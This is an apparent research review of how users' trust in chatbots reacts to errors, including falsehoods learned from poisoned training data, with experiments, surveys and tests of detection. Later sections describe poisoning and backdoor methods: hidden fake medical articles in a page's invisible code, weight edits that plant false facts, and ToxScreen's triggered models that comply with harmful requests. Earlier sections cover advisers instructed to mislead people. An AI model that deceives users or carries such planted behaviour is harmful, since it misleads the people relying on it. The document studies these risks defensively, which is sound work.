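In the first four chats of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with participants who got no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the false one. These participants rejected about half of the false claims but were no more skeptical of the adviser in the final chat. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

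This kind of resistance also requires some knowledge of the subject. The researchers combined all four experiments and estimated how much more persuasive the AI adviser was when it argued for the truth. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for participants who had been 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they would usually be closer to 50%. High confidence was also a poor guide to who was right. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

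People who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 points for each standard deviation higher they scored on the questionnaire. This suggests that effort protects people more than a general belief in their own expertise does, although the experiments didn't manipulate either one.

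Jones and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted the adviser. After four confirmed errors in Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right. Yet 61% had just followed the consistently wrong adviser on the last question. Many people can evidently distrust a system in general and still accept its answer to a question they find difficult.

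When participants got no feedback, their ratings of the advisers still differed in some ways that their behavior didn't. In Experiment 2, they rated how often each adviser had been wrong on a seven-point scale, giving the consistently right one 3.0 and the consistently wrong one 4.0. They also rated the consistently right adviser as more reliable, 4.5 to 3.9, but that difference could be due to chance. Someone who relied only on these questionnaires would overestimate how well people protected themselves.

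Even when people knew that the adviser was often wrong, they couldn't tell why. In Experiment 1, participants rated two explanations for the consistently wrong adviser's false statements. They gave honest error 5.7 out of 7 and deliberate instruction to mislead, which was the correct explanation, 5.9.

### AI advisers and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online. Of these, 263 made the decisions, 140 with advice from GPT-5 and 123 with advice from another participant. In the first four chats, advisers argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time, and everyone got feedback. Over all five chats, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. The odds of ending up with the adviser's answer were about 3.2 times as high with the AI (95% interval roughly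 2.4 to 4.2).

GPT-5's skill at making an argument probably explains much of the 18-point difference. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and much more likely to use mathematics. The human advisers had to defend an answer they had been given, which in 48% of chats was not their own, and many knew little about the question. The comparison doesn't show that people trust advice more because it comes from an AI. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, and while nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, 53% of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI.

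An adviser's record affected its influence more when the adviser was an AI than when it was human. In the last chat of Experiment 4, 90% of participants followed the AI that had always been right and 55% followed the AI that had been right half the time, a difference of 35 points (about 22 to 48). For human advisers, the shares were 51% and 45%, a difference of 6 points (about −12 to 24). Even the AI that had been wrong half the time therefore persuaded about as many people as the human who had always been right. Older research is broadly consistent with the effect of an AI's record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and a 2019 study by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that people relied more on systems described as more accurate.

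### Errors that readers could find in an explanation

Chatbots often explain their answers, and a careful reader may be able to spot a mistake in the explanation without outside feedback. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often people do. Each of 800 online participants saw one picture with a short text about a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Some participants saw the reasoning unaltered. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

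| Reasoning | Reported an error (95% interval) | Agreement, 1–7 | Trust, 1–7 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% (9.6 to 19.8) | 4.21 | 3.23 (2.99 to 3.47) |
| Step removed | 39.4% (32.6 to 46.6) | 4.00 | 2.86 (2.67 to 3.06) |
| Contradiction | 69.0% (62.6 to 75.4) | 3.52 | 2.33 (2.15 to 2.51) |
| Invented detail | 66.3% (59.5 to 72.6) | 3.38 | 2.22 (2.03 to 2.41) |

Trust fell most for the kinds of error that people noticed most, and a rough calculation suggests that much of the loss came from those who noticed. Compared with intact reasoning, removing a step lowered average trust by 0.37 points and raised the share of people who reported an error by 23.9 percentage points. If only those additional people lost trust, they lost about 1.5 points each. The same calculation gives 1.7 points for contradictions and 2.0 for invented details. We would expect these similar values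 if people who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who saw intact reasoning, but group averages can't prove that individual participants reacted this way.

Across individual responses, people who reported an error tended to report less trust (*r* = −0.45) and less agreement (*r* = −0.29). Finding an error may lead people to reject the verdict, but they may also look harder for errors when they dislike the verdict. Park and colleagues found that trust and agreement were closely related (*r* = 0.82), which fits their view that people judge a system largely by whether they like its conclusion.

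Confident wording in the reasoning, such as "definitely" and "without doubt", lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half the participants would report an error with neutral wording, about 38% would report it with confident wording. The confident wording hardly changed trust or agreement.

People would probably notice a falsehood learned from consistent training data less often than they noticed the invented details in this experiment. Park and colleagues' participants could compare the reasoning with a picture, and the questionnaire prompted them to consider whether the reasoning contained an error. A model that had learned that Berlin is the capital of France could write a fluent paragraph about Berlin without contradicting itself, and nothing on the screen would show that the city was wrong.

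### Ten answers to the same question

Users who have nothing else to check an answer against can ask again. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) studied how people interpret repeated answers. They showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers, in varying order. Each participant saw answers to only one question, such as who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or which of three women has an older brother.

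Several participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign of reliability. One who had asked about Jupiter and Saturn said, "I'm always getting the same main answer, I wouldn't even check Google." Another assumed the model was drawing on a reliable source. GPT-4 gave conflicting answers about the three women, and a participant who saw those answers said they made the model look as if it had no idea.

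Comparing answers this way works well against random error, because a user who sees answers that disagree, like DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, has reason not to rely on them. When the error is consistent, the answers agree, so a user who compared them would become more certain of the false answer. Swoopes and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask what happens if a model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one.

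Their evidence shows that some people reason this way, but not how many. The main statistical test found no significant effect of the number of answers on trust, and with 19 participants it could have detected only a large one. One participant didn't see disagreement as a weakness, and thought that varied answers about the light bulb showed how much the model knew. The researchers also didn't compare consistently wrong answers with consistently right ones.

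### Instructed errors and learned errors

The AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments could have given the correct answers if their instructions had allowed it. They abandoned their assigned position in 8.0% of the chats in which they had to argue for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to argue for the truth. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, they gave up the false position 54% of the time. A model that had learned a falsehood in training might back down less often, because its weights would favor the false answer, or more often, because nobody would have told it to win the argument.

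The instruction to persuade could also make these advisers more persuasive than a chatbot that simply gives a wrong answer. They were prompted to build rapport, and participants were more likely to be persuaded when an adviser's first message flattered them, though flattery wasn't randomly assigned and may not have caused the difference. The one-line hints are closer to a bare wrong answer. Without feedback, 16–19% of participants gave up their most confident correct answer after reading one, compared with 38–48% after a chat. An ordinary chatbot answer usually includes reasons but no sustained attempt to persuade, so its effect might fall somewhere in between.

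A consistently wrong adviser in these experiments also made errors across unrelated subjects, such as canoes, card tricks and lightning. A model trained on a narrow set of false texts would instead be wrong about one subject and give the same false answer each time, so its users would see less evidence of a general problem. The experiments lasted a single session and used two-choice questions, and participants were not paid for correct answers, so people with more at stake might check more carefully.

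A more direct experiment could use a poisoned model and its matched control, like those that Tian and Rizoiu trained for their guessing game. Each participant would use one of the two models for the affected topic and several unaffected ones, and would get feedback on only some answers. Comparing the two groups would show how much distrust the falsehood itself caused and whether that distrust spread to the unaffected topics.

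### How a bad experience carries over

A user who sees a model make several confident errors may distrust its later answers for a long time. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and had to rely on the system's stated confidence. For each question, they decided whether the system was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then saw the correct result.

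In one group, the system gave five wrong answers with high confidence after the first ten questions, then returned to normal for the remaining 45. Participants in this group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group that never saw those errors. They correctly judged 78% of the system's answers, compared with 89% in the control group. People also won money by correctly predicting that the system was wrong, so the bets show how well they thought they could tell its good answers from its bad ones, not purely how much they trusted it.

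The researchers also varied the number of confident errors users saw in a row. After a single error, bets fell by 0.5 cents, which could have been chance. They fell by 0.8 cents after three errors and 1.4 cents after five, but seven or nine errors had no larger effect than five. Bets had hardly recovered by the last 20 questions.

The errors in that comparison covered more than one subject. Distrust can spread beyond a poisoned topic only if users carry an impression from one kind of question to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured this with 240 participants who used the same simulated assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten problems per task, with the tasks in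 random order, and saw the correct answer after every problem. Before each task and after each problem, they estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right.

Participants carried part of their opinion into the next task. For every 10 points higher their final estimate was on one task, their first estimate on the next was 3.0 points higher (95% interval about 2.1 to 3.8). If errors on one topic lowered a user's estimate from 80% to 40%, we would therefore expect their first estimate on the next topic to be about 12 points lower.

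The likely effect on behavior is smaller. Biswas and colleagues also measured how strongly these estimates predicted whether people let the assistant answer for them. By their figures, a 12-point drop in the estimate would reduce the chance that a user delegates a question from 60% to about 55%. This is a rough guide because it combines two statistical relationships, neither of which proves cause and effect.

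The carryover may also partly reflect differences between people, since an optimist will tend to give high estimates for every task. The researchers tried to account for this by giving each participant a separate baseline. The carryover was 3.0 points with this adjustment and 4.3 in a simpler analysis without it, so personal differences probably explain some of the larger figure. Controlling for participants' knowledge of AI and enjoyment of effortful thinking made almost no further difference.

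Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. All three tasks used what appeared to be the same assistant, so poor results on one are some evidence of how carefully its developers built it. A user could reasonably lower their expectations a little for the other tasks and then adjust them with experience. Participants did adjust, but only about half as much after each answer as they would have under a standard statistical rule. Users could therefore be slow both to lose trust on a poisoned topic and to regain it on a sound one.

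Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy mattered more than its actual accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for a person's estimate at the end of one task, the assistant's actual success rate in that task didn't help predict the person's first estimate in the next. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding about feedback. Errors that a user never discovers shouldn't lower their trust in the assistant on other topics, while a user who wrongly thinks it has failed may distrust it on all of them.

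Distrust can also spread from one system to another. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes earlier work on "algorithmic transference", in which an AI's failure affected people's opinions of other AIs more than a human's failure affected their opinions of other humans. The paper extends this work to moral judgments. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, participants who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and they generalized less when a human did the same. If factual errors have a similar effect, a falsehood learned by one chatbot could reduce users' trust in other chatbots that were never trained on the false texts.

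## Surveys and interviews: how errors become distrust

A hallucination is a plausible but false answer from a language model. The term covers such answers whatever their origin, including random guesses and errors learned from consistently biased data. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked ChatGPT users whether hallucinations had changed their trust in language models. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

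The researchers surveyed 192 people online from December 6, 2024 to January 8, 2025. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the results don't represent the general public. Most participants lived in Germany or Switzerland. Five had never used a language model and only explained why. The other 187 got four multiple-choice and 11 open questions, including whether they knew hallucinations existed, whether they had noticed any, and whether this had affected their trust.

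### Losing trust without having noticed an error

The 31% is not the share of people who lost trust because of an error in their own conversations. Only 68% of participants said they had ever noticed a hallucination; 18% said they hadn't, and 14% were unsure. If all these percentages refer to the same 187 people, between 19% and 51% had both noticed a hallucination and lost some trust.

The survey itself also apparently lowered the trust of two participants who hadn't known about hallucinations until it showed them an example. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The other had used ChatGPT to summarize a lot of texts and now wondered whether to give it up.

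Participants who already knew about hallucinations described a slower change. One once believed, "almost naively", that ChatGPT would probably answer every question correctly. Another had gone back to Google for information, and a third had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before.

Of those who had noticed a hallucination, 58% said they recognized it mainly by the poor quality of the content. Others mentioned answers that were inconsistent or contradicted common sense. A falsehood learned from consistent training data may have none of these signs. The 49% whose trust was unchanged could therefore include people who had accepted such a falsehood without realizing it.

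### Trust that varies with the stakes

About 11% of participants said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be acceptable but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Another relied on it for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions in a field they knew nothing about.

Checking only important answers limits the harm from errors of all kinds, but it doesn't direct a user's suspicion at the poisoned topic. A user who does this would look up a drug dosage even if the model had it right, but accept a false capital city.

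Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations led people to recalibrate their trust rather than lose it in general. The comments support this for many participants, but nearly a third had a significant loss of trust, which is too many to dismiss. Calibrated trust must also match a system's real accuracy. The survey didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT was for these users, so it can't show whether their trust became better or worse calibrated.

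Self-reports about checking are also uncertain. In this survey, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Some who said they checked everything also said they accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. By contrast, the researchers cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

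### Six experts and a state called a city

*SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which distrust spread from small errors. SpheriCity is a chatbot that answers questions about 36 reports on how cities use materials and handle waste. It retrieves passages from the reports, and GPT-4o-mini writes an answer from them. Six sustainability experts rated three prepared answers to each of 13 questions and could add comments. The three answers differed in how the system had searched the reports.

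One expert noticed that some answers called Florida a city, and that an answer about Southeast Asia included Panama City, which is in Central America. Another also objected to the treatment of Florida. According to the researchers, participants took these mistakes as signs that the system might be misrepresenting the reports or overgeneralizing from them. The researchers conclude that one factual error, such as a misplaced city, can be enough for an expert to reject a whole response.

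The evidence for this is limited and mixed. The published comments about geography come from only two people, and nobody measured the experts' trust before and after they saw the errors. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers based on a search for passages with similar meaning scored about a third of a point higher than answers based on a map of linked concepts. But the higher-rated answers sometimes contained the subtle errors that the experts complained about.

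Still, the experts' inference was reasonable. The same language model wrote all the answers from the same reports, so an answer that places Panama in Asia could reflect a fault that affects other cities too. The experts could see the mistake because they knew basic geography and the reports. They would have had more trouble spotting a false recycling rate for a city they had never studied.

### What large surveys measure

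Large surveys report very different levels of trust in AI, partly because they ask different questions. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their work. Of the 33,244 who answered, 33% trusted it and 46% distrusted it (*Developer Survey 2025*, 2025).

A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% had some level of trust, a huge increase from 31%. Most of this increase can't be taken at face value because the possible answers had changed. The 2026 survey asked how much respondents trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and 14,304 people chose among these answers:

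| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines every answer that begins with "trust." A developer who somewhat distrusted AI output in 2025 could honestly say in 2026 that they trust it when they can easily verify it, though trusting code only after testing it is arguably trust in the test. The share who trust AI for many tasks is 23%, and the share who trust it for important decisions is under 7%.

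Even the starting point is uncertain, because Stack Overflow has given 29%, 31% and 33% as the level of trust in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the 29% figure, down from 40%, comes from the company's own analysis. The share of developers with a favorable view of AI tools is a more comparable measure, and it rose only from about 60% to 62%. The share with an unfavorable view also rose, from 20% to just under 22%.

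Users often discover errors in AI-written code because it may fail when they run it. In the 2025 survey, 66% of respondents named "almost right" solutions as a frustration. Errors that developers encounter in their own work are therefore a plausible source of distrust, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback also made people more cautious. But respondents weren't asked whether these frustrations caused their distrust. Strong distrust was more common among developers with at least ten years of experience (20.7%) than among those with one to five (17.5%). Experienced developers may catch more errors, or they may be more attached to working without AI.

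Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* reports an even lower figure from Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. In Sonar's survey of 1,149 developers, 4% fully trusted that AI-generated code works correctly. Full trust is a very high standard, and a careful developer might not fully trust a colleague's code either. But 48% fully agreed that they always check AI-generated code before adding it to a project, so many developers apparently rely on code they don't fully trust.

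Most of the general public report some trust in chatbots. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, and 38% did on personal relationships.

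People trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but on most topics they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots. Some readers could therefore believe a chatbot's false claim about an election over a correct newspaper report.

The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and region, but not in experience with AI. Nearly 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, whereas a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC put the national figure at 58%, as Enock and Margetts note. The survey also asked people who had never used a chatbot about their trust, and their answers can only reflect reputation, news or general attitudes.

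| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 33,244 developers | Accuracy of AI output | 33% trust it, 46% distrust it |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,304 developers | Conditions for trusting AI output | 87% trust it under some condition |
| Sonar, published in January 2026 | 1,149 developers | Whether AI-generated code works correctly | 4% fully trust it |
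| Enock and Margetts, December 2025 | 2,002 UK adults | Accuracy of chatbot information, by topic | 38–70% trust it at least somewhat |

### Reputation, slant and other causes of distrust

Tech Trenches reports that in a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. People can be concerned about AI without distrusting its answers, for example if they fear for their jobs because they think a chatbot is accurate.

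The manager of programming teams who wrote that article adds that only a minority of the people who distrust AI-generated code can point to a specific failure. This is one manager's impression, but it fits the participants who lost trust after seeing an example in a survey. People can learn to distrust a model from a colleague's story or a headline, without having caught a mistake themselves.

People who use AI more also tend to view it more favorably. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% of all respondents and 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably. In a smaller poll in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Good experiences may increase trust, but people who distrust AI may also use it less or stop using it. A survey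 of current users would miss anyone who had already stopped because of a bad error.

Political slant could lower trust even if every sentence in an answer is accurate. Consistently biased training data could plausibly produce such a slant, as in Waight and colleagues' work on state media. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with a language model about economic misconceptions. The model was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. The researchers asked separately how much participants trusted chatbots to give reliable information. Persuasiveness and trust can differ, since someone may resist a chatbot's argument about taxes and still trust it for a recipe.

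*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots with different political leanings as fact-checkers of news headlines. Correct verdicts had medium to large effects on people's trust in both true and false headlines. Participants' perceived political distance from the chatbot mattered only when the headline was also politically distant from them. The study measured trust in the headlines, so it shows whether people accepted the chatbot's verdicts, not what they thought of the chatbot.

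The two experiments suggest that perceived bias reduces a model's influence in some cases, but neither establishes that users who perceive a slant come to distrust the model on unrelated subjects. Users who share the slant may not perceive it, so a model trained on biased text could lose the trust of some users and keep the trust of others.

Flattery can also reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants who used a model designed to flatter and agree with them reported less trust afterwards, though the drop was less than one point on the rating scale. Trust rose in the control group, which also followed the model's output more often. The study predates current chatbots, but it shows how a model's manner can lead to distrust. The experts who reviewed SpheriCity were similarly skeptical of fluent answers without traceable sources, whether or not those answers contained errors.

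### Five wrong answers on one topic

The following example uses invented numbers. A user expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time and gives this expectation the weight of 20 past answers, 18 right and two wrong. The user then asks five questions about a poisoned topic and finds out that all five answers are wrong. If the user keeps one count for everything, the expected reliability becomes

18 / (18 + 2 + 5) = 18 / 25 = 72%.

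The chatbot is still right 90% of the time on every other topic. A user who tracks its accuracy separately for each topic would keep expecting 90% on those topics and lower their expectations only for the poisoned one.

How far that expectation falls depends on how much weight the user gives the chatbot's general record when asking about a new topic. If the record counts as all 20 answers, the expectation is again 72%, far too high for a topic on which the chatbot is almost always wrong. If it counts as only two answers (1.8 right and 0.2 wrong), the expectation is 1.8/7, or about 26%.

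| How the user counts | Expected reliability on the poisoned topic | Expected reliability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One count for everything | 72% | 72% |
| Separate counts, general record weighted as 20 answers | 72% | 90% |
| Separate counts, general record weighted as two answers | 26% | 90% |

The user who keeps a single count trusts the chatbot too much on the poisoned topic and too little on everything else. If they rely only on sources they consider at least 80% reliable, they will stop using the chatbot. If they keep using it, it must give 45 correct answers in a row before their count returns to 90% (63 out of 70). Someone who has stopped asking never sees those answers, so their distrust can last even if the developer corrects the falsehood.

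Real users seem to fall between these patterns. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a final estimate 10 points lower on one task was associated with a first estimate about 3 points lower on the next. If the same relationship held here, a drop from 90% to 72% on the poisoned topic would lower the expectation for the next topic to about 85%. A drop to 26% would lower it to about 71%, slightly below the 72% that a single count gives. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment's tasks, but it suggests that a severe failure on one topic could greatly lower users' expectations for other topics, even if they partly separate them.

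The interviews and surveys include examples of people judging a model as a whole and of people judging it by topic, but they don't show how common either is. The participant who began to doubt every past answer came close to judging the model as a whole. Others distrusted ChatGPT for most purposes but trusted it for one. UK adults reported less trust on relationships than on health or elections, so the public distinguishes between some broad subjects. But "health issues" is much broader than vaccines, and nobody in that survey rated their trust on a topic before and after finding an error.

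### When general distrust is reasonable

A user who finds five errors on one topic doesn't know whether the fault ends there. The errors are some evidence of a narrow fault. Suppose that the user considers two explanations:

- The model is wrong 90% of the time on this topic but right 90% of the time on others.
- The model has become unreliable everywhere and is now right only half the time.

The probability of five wrong answers is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if the fault is narrow and 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if it is general, so the errors are about 19 times as likely with a narrow fault. But the user's conclusion also depends on what they believed beforehand. A user who had thought a general fault 19 times as likely as a narrow one would now consider them equally likely. Many users have probably never heard that a model can be consistently wrong about one subject and reliable on the rest.

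Checking answers on other topics helps show whether the fault is narrow or general. The probability of three correct answers on unrelated topics is 73% if the fault is narrow and 12.5% if it is general, so three correct answers favor the narrow explanation by another factor of about six. Users who rely on the chatbot because they have no other source can't check those answers, and it is reasonable for them to trust it less on all topics until they can.

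It can also be hard to tell which questions a bias affects. When questions didn't mention arson, Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models still often produced claims that police had arrested arsonists. A user who distrusted only answers to questions about arson would have missed most of these errors. It therefore makes sense to distrust answers on related subjects somewhat, and answers on distant subjects less. The case for distrusting the whole system is stronger if mistakes turn up in several unrelated subjects, or in a step that every answer depends on.

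General caution also does little harm when answers are easy to check. A doctor who looks up every dosage doesn't need to know which questions a fault affects. Caution does more harm when it leads someone to give up a useful tool with nothing better to replace it.

### Why a survey can't identify poisoned data as the cause

A respondent can report that they found a false answer and then lost trust. But they can't observe whether the answer came from biased training data, or whether they would have kept their trust if they hadn't seen the answer. We would need to know both to attribute the loss of trust to biased data.

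Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey responses with chat logs. Logs could confirm that the false answer appeared and might show whether the chatbot had searched the web, but they wouldn't show what was in the training data. Even if researchers knew the false texts were there, they would need a matched control to show that the model would have answered correctly without them.

Surveys also miss errors that users never discover. If a falsehood convinces everyone who reads it, nobody will report losing trust because of it, so a survey could miss the most effective poisoning. Respondents may also blame poisoned data for errors with other causes, especially after news about groups that set out to make models less trustworthy. An increase in such responses would show that people had heard about poisoning, but not that they had encountered its effects.

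A survey could better link distrust to training data if a developer confirmed that the data had contained a particular falsehood. Researchers could then compare trust between users who had asked about that subject and users who hadn't. The two groups would still differ in their interests and knowledge, so a difference in trust could have other causes.

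## Tests of detection and repair

Somebody has to find a falsehood before a developer can confirm that it was in the training data. A few research groups have planted false facts in models and then tested ways to catch the wrong answers or trace them to the training data. But much of the research on detecting poisoned models focuses on triggers, and most routine checks measure averages or text quality.

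### How many questions it takes to find one bad topic

Suppose that a poisoned topic makes up 0.1% of the questions a tester might ask. The probability that *n* random questions include the topic at least once is

1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is about 39% for 500 questions and 95% for 3,000. Asking about the topic isn't enough to expose the problem, though. If the model gets 5% of ordinary questions wrong and 90% of those on the poisoned topic, a test of 3,000 questions yields about 153 wrong answers, and only about three of them concern that topic.

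A single wrong answer on a topic is weak evidence of poisoning. It is 18 times as likely if the topic is poisoned (90% against 5%), but if only one topic in 1,000 is poisoned, the error is still far more likely to be an ordinary one. Each further wrong answer, to a different question on the same topic, multiplies the odds by another 18:

| Wrong answers in a row on one topic | Probability that the topic is poisoned |
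|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 99% |

Testers can therefore learn much more if they count errors by topic. Suppose they ask five questions on each of 1,000 topics and flag every topic with at least four wrong answers. This rule would catch a poisoned topic 92% of the time and flag only about one in 33,000 sound topics. A single overall score for the same 5,000 questions would hide the poisoned topic's errors among about 250 ordinary ones.

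Real models are weaker on some subjects than on others, so the rule would raise more false alarms than this. If a model gets 40% of questions on a subject wrong through ignorance alone, the rule would flag that subject about 9% of the time. Testers can distinguish bias from ignorance by checking whether the wrong answers agree with one another, since ignorance tends to produce varied errors.

The larger problem is that the testers need a list of topics and the right answers. Testing a million facts with five questions each would take five million questions, and nobody would have thought to include "vegetative electron microscopy" before anyone had noticed the phrase.

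### Asking again, and asking a second model

Asking a model the same question again takes less work than checking its answers against a key. Many methods for detecting errors do this and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that they are true. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested what happens when a model repeats the same mistake. They collected wrong answers from four models on science and trivia questions and had the models answer each question 15 more times. They called a mistake a self-consistent error if all the answers had the same meaning.

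They then scored several detection methods by the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of meanings among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model judges whether its own answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
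| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same classifier plus one for a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The ranges cover all four models and both sets of questions. Those for the classifiers come from the harder test, in which each classifier was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

The first method cannot detect self-consistent errors. It relies on variation between answers, so it gives an error that the model always repeats the same low risk rating as a correct answer that never varies. It can even do worse than chance, because some correct answers vary and it rates them as riskier than the repeated error.

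Making models larger doesn't seem to solve this problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

A second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But these errors arose without any planted data, and Tan and colleagues did not establish their causes. False pages on the public web can reach several developers at once, so a second model is a useful check only if it hasn't learned from the same false texts. The microscopy phrase, for instance, turned up in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

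### What text filters and average scores measure

Spam filters check for signs such as repetition and odd formatting, and toxicity filters check for insults, threats and hateful language. "The capital of France is Berlin" has none of these and differs from the true sentence by only one word, so a filter needs a source of facts to detect the error. This fits the results of Graf and colleagues, in which filters often rejected planted comments for reasons unrelated to their content. Filters for factual errors exist, but Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) notes that they tend to be limited in scope because of the extra work they require.

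Human reviewers can also miss false text if they see only the web page as displayed. According to NYU Langone, where Alber's colleague Eric Oermann works, the team showed that an attacker could hide fake articles in a page's invisible code, where a crawler might still collect them. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anesthesia.

Benchmark averages also miss false facts inserted into a model without poisoned text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an attack that inserts incorrect biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers validated the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

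### ToxScreen and the search for triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a large test for methods that examine a finished model. They fine-tuned about 800 poisoned models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some comply with harmful requests after a trigger, some label dangerous messages as safe, and some become very negative. The auditor can inspect the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

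The most successful method was a simple search that inserts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three other methods were more elaborate, using the model's gradients to construct a trigger step by step, but they never found the planted one.

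This result somewhat overstates how well the search works, because the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase of several words. Many random tokens also produced the unwanted behavior. In one model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of the candidates produced it, so it was meaningless that the trigger ranked first.

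None of the attacks plants a false fact. The closest makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk when he comes up, with no special word in the prompt. The strongest versions did so in 55–100% of the answers that discussed him, depending on the base model, and in at most 3% of cases when the prompt did not mention him. Hughes and colleagues describe this attack as the stealthiest in the collection, because an auditor who doesn't already suspect the target can't find it by searching over tokens. An auditor who did suspect it would only have to ask a few questions about Musk. A false belief without a trigger is hard to find for the same reason, and testing ordinary topics is more relevant than searching for strange tokens.

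A planted behavior can also spread to related subjects, which makes it easier to find. One model had learned to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. It also complied up to 97% of the time when requests contained the names of Donald Trump or Barack Obama. If false beliefs spread similarly, a tester might find one without asking about the exact subject of the false texts.

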